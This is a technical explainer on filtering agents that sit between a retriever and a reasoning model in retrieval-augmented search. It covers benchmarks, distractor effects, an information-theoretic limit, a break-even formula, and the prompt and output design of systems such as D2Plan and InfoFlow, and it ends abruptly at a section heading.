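# Filtering agents between the retriever and the reasoning model

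## Retrieval, the reasoner and the filter between them

A filtering agent is a language model that reads search results before another language model does. It judges whether the results contain the needed information, keeps the parts that do and discards the rest. Filtering agents are used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from retrieved documents as well as from what it learned in training. Retrieval is meant to make up for training data that stop at some date and cover obscure subjects thinly.

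The simplest form of RAG searches once, using the user's question or a rewording of it as the query. A search component called the retriever compares the query with every passage in a collection and returns a ranked list. Older retrievers such as BM25 score a passage by the words it shares with the query. Newer ones turn the query and passages into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and return the passages whose vectors are nearest to the query's. The system keeps the first k passages, often five, as the candidate documents and copies them with the question into the context window of the reasoner, the model that writes the answer. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

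Retrievers often miss the answer. In *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023) tested a vector-based retriever on a benchmark of short factual questions. The top passage contained the answer for 50.1% of the questions, and at least one of the top five did for 74.1%. Retrieving more passages (a larger k) therefore makes the evidence more likely to be present, but it also brings in more irrelevant text. Some of this text consists of distractors, which are passages that look relevant but do not support the right answer.

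### Search agents and the place of the filter

A multi-hop question needs several facts, each a clue to the next, so one search is often not enough. A search agent handles such questions by alternating between reasoning and searching. In *Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the reasoner writes out its reasoning until it lacks a fact, then writes a query between two special markers. The surrounding program detects the markers, pauses the reasoner, runs the search and inserts the result into the text. The reasoner then continues and may search again.

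Luo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *InfoFlow*, put the loop into a formula. Let $S_k$ be everything in the reasoner's context at step $k$, $a_k$ the thinking and the queries it produces at that step, and $i_k$ the information that comes back. Then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \circ (a_k, i_k),$$

where $\circ$ means "with the following appended". Nothing ever leaves the context. In a plain search agent $i_k$ is the raw text of the candidate documents, so the context grows roughly in proportion to the number of searches, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RECON*, point out. The amounts can be large. When Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, tested GPT-5 as a search agent, each search returned five documents cut to their first 512 tokens, and with the better retriever the model searched about 22 times per question. That comes to as much as 56,000 tokens of retrieved text for one short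 answer.

The filter changes only $i_k$. It reads the candidate documents and hands the reasoner a short text in their place. (Papers also call it a purifier, refiner, compressor or summarizer.)

Luo, Wu and Feng (2026), in *D2Plan*, give the example of a question about a mine in Madagascar that is rich in a chemical element first discovered in 1791. The question asks on which US holiday the element's discoverer was born. A search agent without a filter sent the query "element discovered in 1791" and got five passages back. Two were about the group 9 elements, one was about group 3, and one was about a Swedish chemist who discovered tantalum in 1802. The fifth was about titanium and contained the one useful fact, that the clergyman William Gregor discovered it in 1791. All five passages stayed in the agent's context. In D2Plan, the reasoner sent a slightly different query, and the filter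 returned a single line naming titanium, Gregor and the mine. The filter labelled that line as the information sought. This label is a relevance verdict, an explicit statement of whether the documents contain what the reasoner asked for. The reasoner then searched for Gregor's date of birth, received another single line (25 December 1761) and answered Christmas.

The unfiltered agent's wrong answer, "Thanksgiving", is poor evidence for filtering, because the agent had correctly picked titanium and Gregor out of the five passages. Its mistake came afterwards, when it searched for a person born on Thanksgiving instead of looking up Gregor's birthday.

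### Rerankers, history compaction and vector compression

Several other techniques also reduce or rearrange what a reasoner reads. A reranker puts the retriever's list into a better order, usually with a slower and more accurate model. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes rerankers that score documents one at a time, compare them in pairs or order the whole list at once. None of these methods shortens the documents themselves. A reranker could move the titanium passage to first place and drop the other four, but it could not cut that passage to its one useful sentence.

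The line between filtering and reranking is not perfectly sharp. One of the two compressors in *RECOMP* (Xu, Shi and Choi, 2023) selects sentences by ranking them, and the paper compares its training to that of a reranker. Unlike a reranker, it ranks sentences rather than longer passages, and it ranks them by how much they help the answering model produce the right output.

History compaction works on text that is already in the context. When an agent's record of thoughts, queries and results grows too long, a model summarizes it and the agent continues from the summary. ReSum, a 2025 system for long web-browsing tasks, uses a summarizer with 32 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues class such methods under memory management, separate from the filtering of search results. The reasoner receives the raw documents at least once before compaction, but never receives them under filtering. The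 refiner in *InfoFlow* is a filter by the definition used here, although the paper's abstract describes it as condensing the search history. In the formula that Luo and colleagues give, the refiner receives only the original question, one query and the results of that query.

Compressing documents into vectors shortens them much further, so the reasoner receives a few strings of numbers instead of words. Verma (2024), in *Contextual Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, reports that one such method, AutoCompressors, produces summaries ten to a hundred times shorter than the original text. Another, xRAG, compresses a document into the space of a single token, according to Shi and colleagues. People cannot read these vectors to check what a document contributed to an answer, which Xu and colleagues give as a reason for having their filter write ordinary prose.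 Using vectors also requires extra training, either of the reasoner or of a module that connects the filter to it. A filter that returns text works with any reasoner, including a commercial model whose parameters are inaccessible.

### From single retrieval to two-agent search

Two training methods come up throughout this history. Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on worked examples, adjusting its parameters to make the output shown in each example more likely. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks, scores each attempt (the score is called the reward), and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more frequent.

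The work from 2023 is dated, but it set the pattern. RECOMP, published that October, retrieves once, compresses the documents and places the result before the question. Its compressors have 110 million and 775 million parameters, while the model that answers the questions has 20 billion. They can also return nothing if the documents don't help, which is an implicit early form of the relevance verdict. FILCO, by Wang and colleagues, followed in November and trains a model to output only the useful sentences of a retrieved passage. Xu and colleagues later grouped FILCO with rerankers as a method that leaves each passage at full length, which seems inconsistent with its sentence-by-sentence selection. A more important limitation for search agents is that FILCO, like RECOMP, was designed for a single retrieval, after which the model answers.

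Search-o1 moved the reading step into the search loop in January 2025. After each search, its Reason-in-Documents module takes as input the reasoning so far, the current query and the retrieved pages. It writes an analysis of the pages and then a short extract, and only the extract goes back into the main line of reasoning. The same model does the main reasoning and reads the documents, but in separate generation runs, so the long documents never enter the main context.

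Systems with two distinct agents followed. InfoFlow, from October 2025, pairs a researcher, which plans and searches, with a refiner that summarizes the results of each query. In RECON, from the same month, Xu and colleagues took Search-R1, a search agent trained by reinforcement learning, and added a three-billion-parameter summarizer that runs after every search. D2Plan, from January 2026, adds a relevance verdict, which its reasoner uses to revise a written plan of sub-questions.

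All three systems use versions of Qwen2.5 with three or seven billion parameters as reasoners. Qwen2.5 dates from September 2024, and its small models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The results therefore show how a filter affects a small reasoner, but not whether a strong one would gain as much.

### Benchmarks and measures

Five sets of questions recur in the evidence. Natural Questions contains mostly single-hop questions, for which one passage can be enough. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built *HotpotQA* from Wikipedia. Each of its questions requires several documents, and the exact sentences that support each answer are marked, so researchers can check whether a filter kept them.

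Models can answer many supposedly multi-hop questions without finding the intermediate facts. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this by joining single-hop questions so that each step depends on the answer to an earlier one. *ConRAG* (2026) gives an example: "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" A system must first find the place, which the question does not name. Each MuSiQue question also comes with its intermediate answers, so researchers can see at which step a system went wrong.

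FRAMES, introduced by Krishna, Krishna and colleagues in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (2024), tests arithmetic, table reading and reasoning about timelines as well as search. Even with exactly the right articles in its context, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 72.9% of the questions correctly in 2024. About four fifths of its errors fell in categories such as calculation and table reading, and better filtering alone would not have fixed most of those. FRAMES comes with links to Wikipedia articles but without hop labels, as *REALHOP* (2026) notes, so any breakdown of its results by hops relies on a count that someone added. The choice of collection also matters. Luo and colleagues searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for D2Plan, but one FRAMES question is about the last time a London club had won the Champions League as of August 2024. No filter could find the answer in that copy, because Chelsea won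 in 2021.

BrowseComp-Plus is the hardest of the five. It takes questions from BrowseComp, a test of persistent web browsing, and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so every system searches the same material. The collection includes human-verified evidence and deliberately gathered distractors. GPT-5 reached 70.1% with a strong retriever in August 2025. A year later, *CAFE* (2026) used a stricter measure and reported that a seven-billion-parameter model scored 4.4% before training and 7.7% after.

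| Benchmark | Questions in the usual test | What a question requires |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | usually one passage |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | several supporting documents |
| MuSiQue | 2,417 | two to four dependent steps |
| FRAMES | 824 | 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 6.1 evidence documents on average |

That stricter measure is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if its wording matches a reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. "December 25" is marked wrong if the reference is "25 December". The alternative is model grading, in which another language model decides whether the answer and the reference agree in substance. Krishna and colleagues tested their grader against human judgments and found 96% agreement. On FRAMES, the larger D2Plan system scored 18.1% by exact match and 31.3% by model grading, so scores from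 different papers are comparable only if they use the same measure.

Both measures depend only on the final answer. A filter can drop evidence that the retriever found (an omission) or give the reasoner a statement that the documents do not support (false evidence), and the reasoner may still answer correctly by luck or from its own knowledge. For this reason, Xu and colleagues call exact match a coarse signal. Evidence recall measures omissions more directly. It is the share of the candidate documents' supporting passages that reaches the reasoner.

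## Why removing text can raise accuracy, and when it lowers it

A search agent can have the right answer in its context and still give a wrong one. In *Mitigating Context Interference for Reliable and Efficient Search Agents*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent, built on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, that was asked who directed the film *Lost Command*. It searched once and received 1,287 tokens. One passage named Masoud Kimiai as the director of *The Command*, an Iranian film from 2005. Another passage was about *Lost Command*, which Mark Robson directed. The agent answered Kimiai. When its context held only 143 tokens, all about *Lost Command*, it answered Robson.

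To measure how often this happens, Xue and colleagues compared the share of all questions for which the agent retrieved a document containing the answer with the share for which it did so and also answered correctly. An agent that used everything it found would score the same on both, but the second share was considerably lower. The gap is only a rough measure of distraction, because a document can contain the words of the answer without supporting it, and a multi-hop question requires other facts too.

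### The masking experiment

Xue and colleagues masked more and more of the agent's earlier documents, queries and thoughts to see which did the harm. They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, without further training, on seven question sets. Each search returned three passages.

| Masked from the context | 7B exact match | 7B searches | 3B exact match | 3B searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 1.4 |
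| Earlier documents | 29.6 | 2.3 | 24.9 | 1.3 |
| Earlier documents and queries | 30.4 | 2.4 | 25.2 | 1.4 |
| Earlier documents, queries and thoughts | 30.3 | 2.7 | 24.8 | 1.5 |

Masking helped the larger model by two to three points and the smaller one by less than one. Most of the larger model's gain from masking old documents came from two of the seven datasets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. On Natural Questions, its score fell from 30.6 to 29.8. Also masking earlier thoughts brought no further gain and led to more searches, probably because the agent could no longer see what it had already looked up. It therefore seems worth keeping an agent's own reasoning but usually not its old documents.

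After all this masking, a considerable gap remained between finding the answer and using it. Xue and colleagues concluded by elimination that the newest documents interfere most, since they could not mask those without leaving the agent nothing to read. But the remaining gap must also include reasoning errors and correct answers in the wrong wording. Their next experiment supports the conclusion better. A trained refiner that shortened each new batch of documents raised the larger model's average to 32.2.

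D2Plan (Luo and colleagues) sorts the failures of existing search agents on questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue. In 63% of the failures, irrelevant passages misled the agent, which the paper calls "reasoning hijacking by peripheral evidence". Another 29% came from bad search chains, in which the agent sent a wrong query or left out a necessary one. Gemini 3 Pro labelled the first error in each run, and its labels agreed fairly well with human ones on 100 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

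The 63% probably overstates what a filter could fix. The class also includes runs in which the agent noticed that its results were irrelevant, rewrote the query several times and still never found the evidence. A filter can't supply a passage the retriever missed. But a crowded context may have caused some of the bad search chains. In one of the paper's examples, the agent lost track of a time limit in the original question and searched for the wrong thing.

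### Distractor harm in stronger models

The agents in these experiments used small models from 2024. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) tested models of similar size under more controlled conditions. Each model received 18 documents per MuSiQue question, two of which held the evidence. Llama-3.1-8B answered 40.45% of the questions correctly when it read only those two documents, and 23.28% on average when it read all 18.

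The position of the evidence mattered too. Ministral-8B scored 29.71% with both evidence documents among the first six and 18.67% with both among the middle six. With one document in each group it scored 21.54%, which is closer to the lower figure. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect, in which overlooking one fact breaks the whole chain of reasoning. When they told the models which two documents to use, accuracy rose by 4.83 to 11.49 points for evidence among the last six. So the models could often combine the facts but had trouble spotting them, which a filter does for them.

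One exception in the same study was Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. It did at least as well with all 18 documents as with the two alone. On a second dataset, it produced about six times as many output tokens with thinking as without.

Larger models vary widely in how much distractors affect them. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions that doctoral students wrote from recent theoretical papers. The models averaged 62.9% with only the relevant documents. Adding distractors on the same topic lowered the average to 51.2%, below the 55.9% they scored with no documents. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 68.3% to 53.7%, and GPT-5.1 from 66.9% to 57.0%. But GPT-5.2 barely changed (71.4% to 71.1%), and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better with the distractors (64.8% to 66.0%).

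The harm a distractor does depends heavily on its content. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% on MuSiQue with clean input and 85.0% with a random document added, but only 37.4% with a misleading text that a language model had written for that question. On SealQA, a set of very hard search questions, the same kind of text lowered its score by less than two points. Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy in noisy contexts fell as models reasoned for longer, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' result for Qwen3-8B. The most likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues used distractors that came with the datasets, while Lee and colleagues used ones written to mislead.

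A single bad document can lower a model's accuracy. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports that changing one document in a model's context to contradict the evidence reduced its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical questions, from 35.09% to 22.81%.

*The Power of Noise* (2024) reported that adding random documents sometimes raised accuracy. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect with the original settings, which included older models and a limit of 15 tokens per answer. The effect weakened or disappeared with ordinary prompts and longer answers, so it is a poor reason to leave irrelevant text in place.

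The most recent measurements concern facts that change, such as sports records, where old and new pages disagree. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini 144 questions about such facts. It answered 70.8% correctly from the evidence alone and 64.6% with outdated pages added. A mixture of outdated pages and pages about slightly different questions lowered the score to 55.6%. Adding fabricated and misdated pages lowered it to 43.1%, or 34.0% if the model could not see where each page came from. Varying the number of outdated pages from 5 to 20 made no significant difference.

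Distractors that are merely on the same topic thus now barely reduce the accuracy of some reasoning models. The harm remains large when documents contradict one another or contain falsehoods. Because of the cost, Hu and colleagues did not run the controlled test on the strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Of the GPT-5.4 failures they reviewed from live web searches, 88.9% involved a mistake after retrieval and 27.8% involved a bad query or missing evidence, and some involved both. Removing text would not have fixed all the mistakes after retrieval, because GPT-5.4 sometimes misread the evidence even without distractors.

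### The data processing inequality

A filter can make evidence easier to use, but it cannot create evidence. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, formalizes this limit. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan et al., 2025) describes the first model in such a pipeline as a noisy channel between the documents and the second model.

Let $A$ be the correct answer, $Q$ the question, $D$ the candidate documents and $F$ the filter's output. The mutual information $I(A;D\mid Q)$ measures how much the documents reduce the uncertainty about the answer for a reader who already knows the question. It is never negative. The filter produces $F$ from $Q$ and $D$ alone, so a reader who has both of these learns nothing more about $A$ from $F$. In symbols, $I(A;F\mid Q,D)=0$. The information that $D$ and $F$ provide together can take either of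 two forms:

$$I(A;D,F\mid Q)=I(A;D\mid Q)+I(A;F\mid Q,D)=I(A;F\mid Q)+I(A;D\mid Q,F).$$

The term $I(A;F\mid Q,D)$ is zero and $I(A;D\mid Q,F)$ is at least zero, so

$$I(A;F\mid Q)\le I(A;D\mid Q).$$

The two sides are equal only if the filter dropped nothing that bears on the answer.

A filter cannot raise the accuracy of an ideal reader, one that weighs every passage correctly however long the text is, because such a reader already disregards distractors. Language models are not ideal readers. Qwen2.5 answered correctly only from the shorter *Lost Command* text, although the longer one contained all the same information about the director. The possible gain from filtering is the difference between a reasoner's accuracy on the evidence alone and its accuracy on everything the retriever returned.

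In experiments by He and colleagues, summarizing the source text raised accuracy on one dataset and lowered it on another. On LongHealth, a set of questions about long patient records, answers based on summaries from models with seven or eight billion parameters were up to 4 points more accurate than those of GPT-4o reading the records directly. On FinanceBench, which uses company filings, answers based on summaries from models of that size reached only 97% of GPT-4o's accuracy.

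A filter can still help the reasoner by adding a fact from its training that no retrieved document contains. This is consistent with the inequality because an ideal reader would already have the fact, but an actual reasoner may lack it. The added fact may also be wrong. The reasoner receives only the filter's text, so it cannot distinguish correct additions from incorrect ones, or either from evidence in the documents.

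### The break-even condition

Whether a filter raises accuracy depends on how often it loses the evidence. Take a single step of a search for which the retriever did find the evidence. Let $a_{\text{raw}}$ be the reasoner's accuracy when it reads all the documents and $a_{\text{clean}}$ its accuracy on the evidence alone. Let $r$ be the chance that the filter passes the evidence on, and $b$ the reasoner's accuracy when it does not. ($b$ is usually above zero, because the reasoner sometimes knows or guesses the answer.) With the filter, accuracy on the step is

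$$r\,a_{\text{clean}}+(1-r)\,b.$$

The filter helps when this is greater than $a_{\text{raw}}$. Provided that $a_{\text{clean}}$ is greater than $b$, rearranging gives

$$r>\frac{a_{\text{raw}}-b}{a_{\text{clean}}-b}.$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the reasoner is right 70% of the time with all the documents, 85% with the evidence alone and 10% without the evidence. The filter then breaks even if it keeps the evidence $(0.70-0.10)/(0.85-0.10)=0.80$ of the time. If it loses the evidence more than one time in five, it lowers overall accuracy, even though the reasoner is 15 percentage points more accurate with the evidence alone than with all the documents.

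Small differences in accuracy per step compound over several steps. If a question needs four independent steps and all must succeed, the unfiltered agent succeeds with probability $0.70^4=0.24$. A filter with $r=0.86$ raises accuracy to 0.745 on each step and 0.31 on the whole question, while one with $r=0.75$ lowers it to 0.6625 and 0.19. These results also rest on the invented numbers.

The formula assumes that when a filter passes the evidence, it passes nothing else. If some distractors get through and the reasoner's accuracy on the filtered text is 0.80 instead of 0.85, break-even rises from 0.80 to about 0.86, and the better of the two filters would gain almost nothing. If a step needs two passages, $r$ is the chance that both get through, which is 0.81 if each has an independent chance of 0.90.

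Published scores give a rough idea of real break-even points. The table below estimates $b$ as each model's accuracy with no documents.

| Test and model | No documents | Evidence only | Evidence and distractors | Break-even $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 0.95 |
| Ying and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 64.8 | 66.0 | above 1 |
| Ying and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 68.3 | 53.7 | below 0 |
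| Hu and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B, natural distractors | 16.7 | 70.1 | 61.8 | 0.84 |
| Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini, natural distractors | 35.4 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 0.57 |
| Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini, false pages added | 35.4 | 70.8 | 43.1 | 0.22 |

Distractors lower GPT-5.2's accuracy so little that a filter would have to be nearly perfect to help, and even a perfect filter would not help Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro, however, did so badly with distractors that deleting every document would have improved its score. The estimates of $b$ are probably too high, because a filter that loses the evidence often passes on something misleading, which can be worse than passing on nothing. If $b$ were 10% for GPT-5.4-mini with natural distractors, break-even would be 0.75 instead of 0.57.

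Hu and colleagues also tested an actual filter, a reasoning model that judged the documents before the answering model read them. With natural distractors, it lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 55.6% to 52.8% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 61.8% to 58.3%. With false pages added, it raised their accuracy from 43.1% each to 57.6% and 59.0%, respectively. This fits the pattern in the table, where break-even falls as the distractors become more harmful. The losses are only four or five questions out of 144 and could be due to chance, while the gains are more than twenty questions for each model.

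To explain such losses, researchers need to know the filter's evidence recall as well as the final accuracy. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting the two separately. Evidence recall is close to $r$ when one passage is enough to answer. Researchers can then use measured omission rates to tell whether a filter is above or below break-even.

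### When the search found nothing

The break-even condition does not apply if the retriever missed the evidence, because the filter has no evidence to pass on. Such misses are common. Before reinforcement learning, Luo and colleagues' three-billion-parameter system averaged 4.45 searches per MuSiQue question, and in 1.98 of them, no retrieved passage contained an answer to any part of the question.

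When the retrieved documents don't contain the answer, a correct "not found" verdict from the filter lets the agent reword the query and search again, or admit that it does not know. If the agent reads the raw documents instead, it may take a distractor for the answer and build its next query on it. Let $c$ be the chance that the agent eventually gets the step right from the raw documents, $s$ the chance after a correct verdict, and $m$ the chance when the filter wrongly presents a distractor as evidence. If $s$ is greater than $m$, the filter helps when it gives the correct verdict with a probability above $(c-m)/(s-m)$.

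The benefit depends on what a new search can find. If the collection does not contain the answer, further searches are useless and the agent can only decline to answer. Declining is better for a user than a confident error, but exact match scores both as zero, so benchmarks that report only exact match miss part of a verdict's value.

A filter that answers "not found" more readily will be right more often when the evidence is missing, but it will also reject more evidence that is present. A false "not found" does less damage than a silent omission because it signals the agent to search again. In the formula, an explicit verdict raises $b$ and so lowers the break-even point, but it requires an extra search.

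### Where independence fails

The four-step calculation treated the steps as independent, each with the same odds. In a real search, one mistake often leads to others. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) describes a failure called distractor latch in multi-hop chemistry questions. The agent fixes on a family of compounds that resembles the right one, and its later searches reinforce the mistake. Accuracy was 30.9% in runs where this happened and 84.8% in the others, though some of this difference may arise because harder questions are more likely to cause a latch. Lee and colleagues similarly found that giving models search and calculation tools raised accuracy with clean input but lowered it with noisy input. They suggest that early conclusions based on distractors carried over into later steps.

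Unfiltered documents accumulate in the context, so the unfiltered agent's accuracy is also likely to be lower at the fourth step than at the first. If so, assuming an accuracy of 0.70 at every step overstates its performance.

Differences between questions have the opposite effect. Suppose half the questions have a success rate of 0.95 per step and the other half 0.45. The average is still 0.70, but the agent completes all four steps on 43% of questions instead of 24%. Agents can also repeat a failed search, so one bad step does not always lead to a wrong answer.

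The filter and the reasoner may also fail on the same passages, especially if they are versions of the same model. Omitting a passage does little harm if the reasoner would have overlooked it anyway, but much more if the reasoner would have understood it. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from average values of $r$ and $a_{\text{raw}}$. They have to run each question with and without the filter and compare the two results.

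## What the filter is told and what it returns

The reasoner's request limits what a filter can recognize as evidence, and the form of the filter's reply limits what the reasoner can check. D2Plan is a good first example because Luo and colleagues published its prompts and three of its runs.

### D2Plan's loop

The reasoner first decides whether a question needs one fact or several. If it needs several, the reasoner writes a plan, which is an ordered list of sub-questions. Later sub-questions can contain placeholders for the answers to earlier ones. The reasoner then works through the list:

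```
reasoner splits the question into sub-questions 1 to n
i = 1
while i <= n:
    repeat up to 3 times, stopping at a "relevant" verdict:
        reasoner writes a query for sub-question i
        retriever returns 5 passages for the query
        filter reads sub-question i and the passages,
            then returns a verdict and a short text
    if the verdict is "relevant":
        reasoner answers sub-question i
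        reasoner makes sub-question i+1 more specific
        i = i + 1
    else if this is the first such failure:
        reasoner replaces sub-questions i to n with new ones
    else:
        reasoner answers sub-question i without new evidence
        i = i + 1
reasoner writes the final answer
```

For training, Luo and colleagues set limits of three searches per sub-question and one revised plan. The reasoner can skip the search if it already has the answer.

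Each search request contains a query, which goes to the retriever, and a sub-question, which goes to the filter with the five passages. The filter does not receive the original question, the rest of the plan or the reasoner's thoughts. It returns a record with fields for a yes-or-no verdict, the extracted facts and a summary. It fills in the facts if the verdict is "yes" and briefly summarizes each passage if it is "no", leaving the other field empty.

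The prompt lets the filter paraphrase the facts it extracts, but the filter must not repeat the question, include citations or document numbers, or infer anything the documents don't state. It must also name every person and thing in full instead of using pronouns, so that each fact makes sense without the passage around it. For example, in a published run about the baseball player Hod Lisenbee, D2Plan's filter returned "Hod Lisenbee died in Clarksville". A passage that an agent other than D2Plan retrieved for the same question begins "He died at age 89" and gives Clarksville as the place, but the pronoun leaves the person unidentified.

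### From the Basibasy mine to Christmas Day

The mine in the Madagascar question from the first section is the Basibasy mine. D2Plan's reasoner split the question into three parts:

1. Which element, first discovered in 1791, is abundant in the Basibasy mine?
2. On what day was the discoverer of that element born?
3. Which major US holiday goes with that date?

For the first part, the reasoner sent the query "chemical element discovered in 1791 in Madagascar". The filter returned that William Gregor discovered titanium in 1791 and that "Titanium is abundant in the Basibasy mine in Madagascar". The reasoner recorded titanium as its first answer.

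It then rewrote the second sub-question as "On what day was William Gregor, the person who discovered titanium, born?" It could do so because the filter had passed on Gregor's name, although the first sub-question asked only for the element. The rewriting helps the filter as well as the retriever, because the filter does not receive earlier answers and could not interpret a placeholder for one.

After the next search returned Gregor's birthday, the reasoner changed the third sub-question to one about the holiday on December 25. It treated the answer as common knowledge and wrote "Christmas Day" without searching again.

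The filter may not have taken its statement about the mine from a document. The statement repeats the premise of the first sub-question almost word for word, with "titanium" in place of the unknown element. Luo and colleagues do not print the passages that the filter read, but they do print shortened passages from the run of Search-R1, the unfiltered agent that answered "Thanksgiving". None of these mentions the Basibasy mine, although Search-R1 had searched for it by name. One passage lists ilmenite, a titanium ore, among Madagascar's minerals, but the printed part does not connect it with any mine.

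D2Plan used a different query, so one of its passages may have described the mine. Or the passages may have included only the fact that Gregor discovered titanium in 1791, and the filter may have taken the rest from the sub-question. That would break the prompt's rules against inference and against repeating the question.

The reasoner's input does not show which of these happened. The filter returned both facts in one line under the same verdict, without quotation marks or sources, and the passages never entered the reasoner's context. The reasoner then wrote that "the document" stated both.

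The possible error did no harm here, because the year 1791 was enough to identify titanium. A false premise would be more serious. Search-R1, for example, wrongly concluded that "Basibasy mine" was another name for the Ambatovy nickel mine. If D2Plan's reasoner had written that mistake into a sub-question, a filter that copies premises could have returned it as a fact from the documents.

### The query, the question and the reasoning

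Some filters receive less information than D2Plan's. The refiner that Xue and colleagues trained gets only the query and the documents. This is enough when the query fully expresses what the reasoner needs, but queries can drift from that need.

Another of D2Plan's published runs contains such a case. The question asks which chemical element is a homonym of a synonym of a tool for walking dogs (the answer is lead). The first search returned passages about mechanical parts called dogs, and the filter rejected them. The reasoner then wrote a new query about dog clutches, sewing machines and woodworking. The retriever found more passages about mechanical dogs, which matched this query well. A filter with only the query would probably have accepted them. D2Plan's filter still had the sub-question about dog walking and rejected these passages too.

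InfoFlow's filter receives the original question along with the current query. Luo, Qian and colleagues (2026) print its prompt in *Reinforcing Agentic Search Via Reward Density Optimization*, the conference version of the InfoFlow paper. Because the filter has the original question, it can keep a fact that is outside the current query but needed at a later step. If a passage about titanium included Gregor's birthday, a filter given the original question about a holiday could pass the date on and save a search. The reasoner can send several queries at once, and the filter writes a separate text for each.

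The original question can also bias the filter toward a passage that seems to answer the whole question, before the reasoner has established the intermediate facts. To prevent this, the InfoFlow prompt tells the filter to provide information rather than answer the question or the query.

*QREF*, a system by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), adds a query rewriter and a result filter to an existing search agent without retraining the agent. For each query, the filter receives the agent's current reasoning as well as the original question, the query and a list of search results, each with a title, a web address and a short excerpt from the page.

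The reasoning can supply what a short query leaves out, such as which of several people with the same name the agent means. It may also identify the remaining candidates, which the filter needs because one of its tasks is to keep results that narrow them down.

A filter that sees the agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistakes. If the agent is pursuing the wrong person, a page about the right one may look irrelevant. QREF's filter is prompted to discard results that do not fit the intent of the current query, and in this case that intent would be wrong. The filter could then strengthen a distractor latch. A filter without access to the agent's reasoning is a more independent check.

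Search-o1's filter also receives the earlier reasoning. Li and colleagues give an example in which the filter went well beyond the query. The question was how many carbon atoms the product of three reactions has if the starting compound has nine. The model searched for information on the first type of reaction, in which a Grignard reagent adds a carbon group to an aldehyde.

The filter correctly explained that this reaction adds one carbon atom. It then solved the rest of the problem, incorrectly concluding that the final product has 10 carbon atoms because it assumed that the other two reactions add none. The third reaction also adds one, so the correct answer is 11. The query was only about Grignard reactions in general, so the answer of 10 almost certainly came from the filter's own reasoning about the question, but it appeared in the place meant for search results. The reasoner later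 worked through the third reaction itself and answered 11.

These examples show how extra input can bias a filter, but not how often it does. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same filter the same documents with and without each input.

### Numbers, quotations and summaries

The four systems also differ in what their filters send back.

| System | Input besides the documents | Output if something is relevant | Output if nothing is relevant |
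|---|---|---|---|
| D2Plan | current sub-question | "yes" verdict and rewritten facts | "no" verdict and a summary of each passage |
| InfoFlow | original question and current query | free summary | statement that the sources are insufficient, sometimes with suggestions for new queries |
| QREF | original question, current reasoning and current query | numbers of the results to keep | empty list |
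| Search-o1 | earlier reasoning and current query | free text | a fixed sentence saying that it found nothing helpful |

A filter that returns only document numbers, as QREF's does, cannot introduce false evidence of its own, because it writes no statements. It can still omit evidence or let distractors through. It also cannot shorten documents, but this matters little in QREF because the excerpts are already short. When the agent opens a page, the text goes into its context without passing through the filter. However, the agent can open only pages whose addresses it has, so if the filter wrongly rejects a result from its excerpt, the agent may lose access to the whole page.

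Older filters such as FILCO and the sentence-selecting compressor in RECOMP return quoted sentences. A program can check a quotation by searching for its exact words in the documents, but a sentence can lose its meaning outside its passage. For example, "He died at age 89" is of no use to the reasoning model if nothing else in its input identifies "he".

A free-form summary can replace a pronoun with the name it refers to and combine facts from several passages. But its wording need not appear in any document, so it can't be verified simply by matching its text against the sources.

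Source identifiers would restore part of that check. If D2Plan's filter had to give a passage number after each fact, the reasoner or a program could look up the passage cited for the Basibasy mine statement. A copied premise would have either no number or the number of a passage that does not support it. A number alone would not prove a fact, because the filter can cite the wrong passage.

D2Plan's prompt forbids document numbers, but every positive result in the published runs still begins with "Doc 1". This is apparently a fixed part of the format, though a reader could easily mistake it for a citation. The prompts for InfoFlow and Search-o1 do not ask for sources. QREF's output preserves them without a special instruction, because the results it keeps still have their titles and addresses.

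### "Not found" and an empty result

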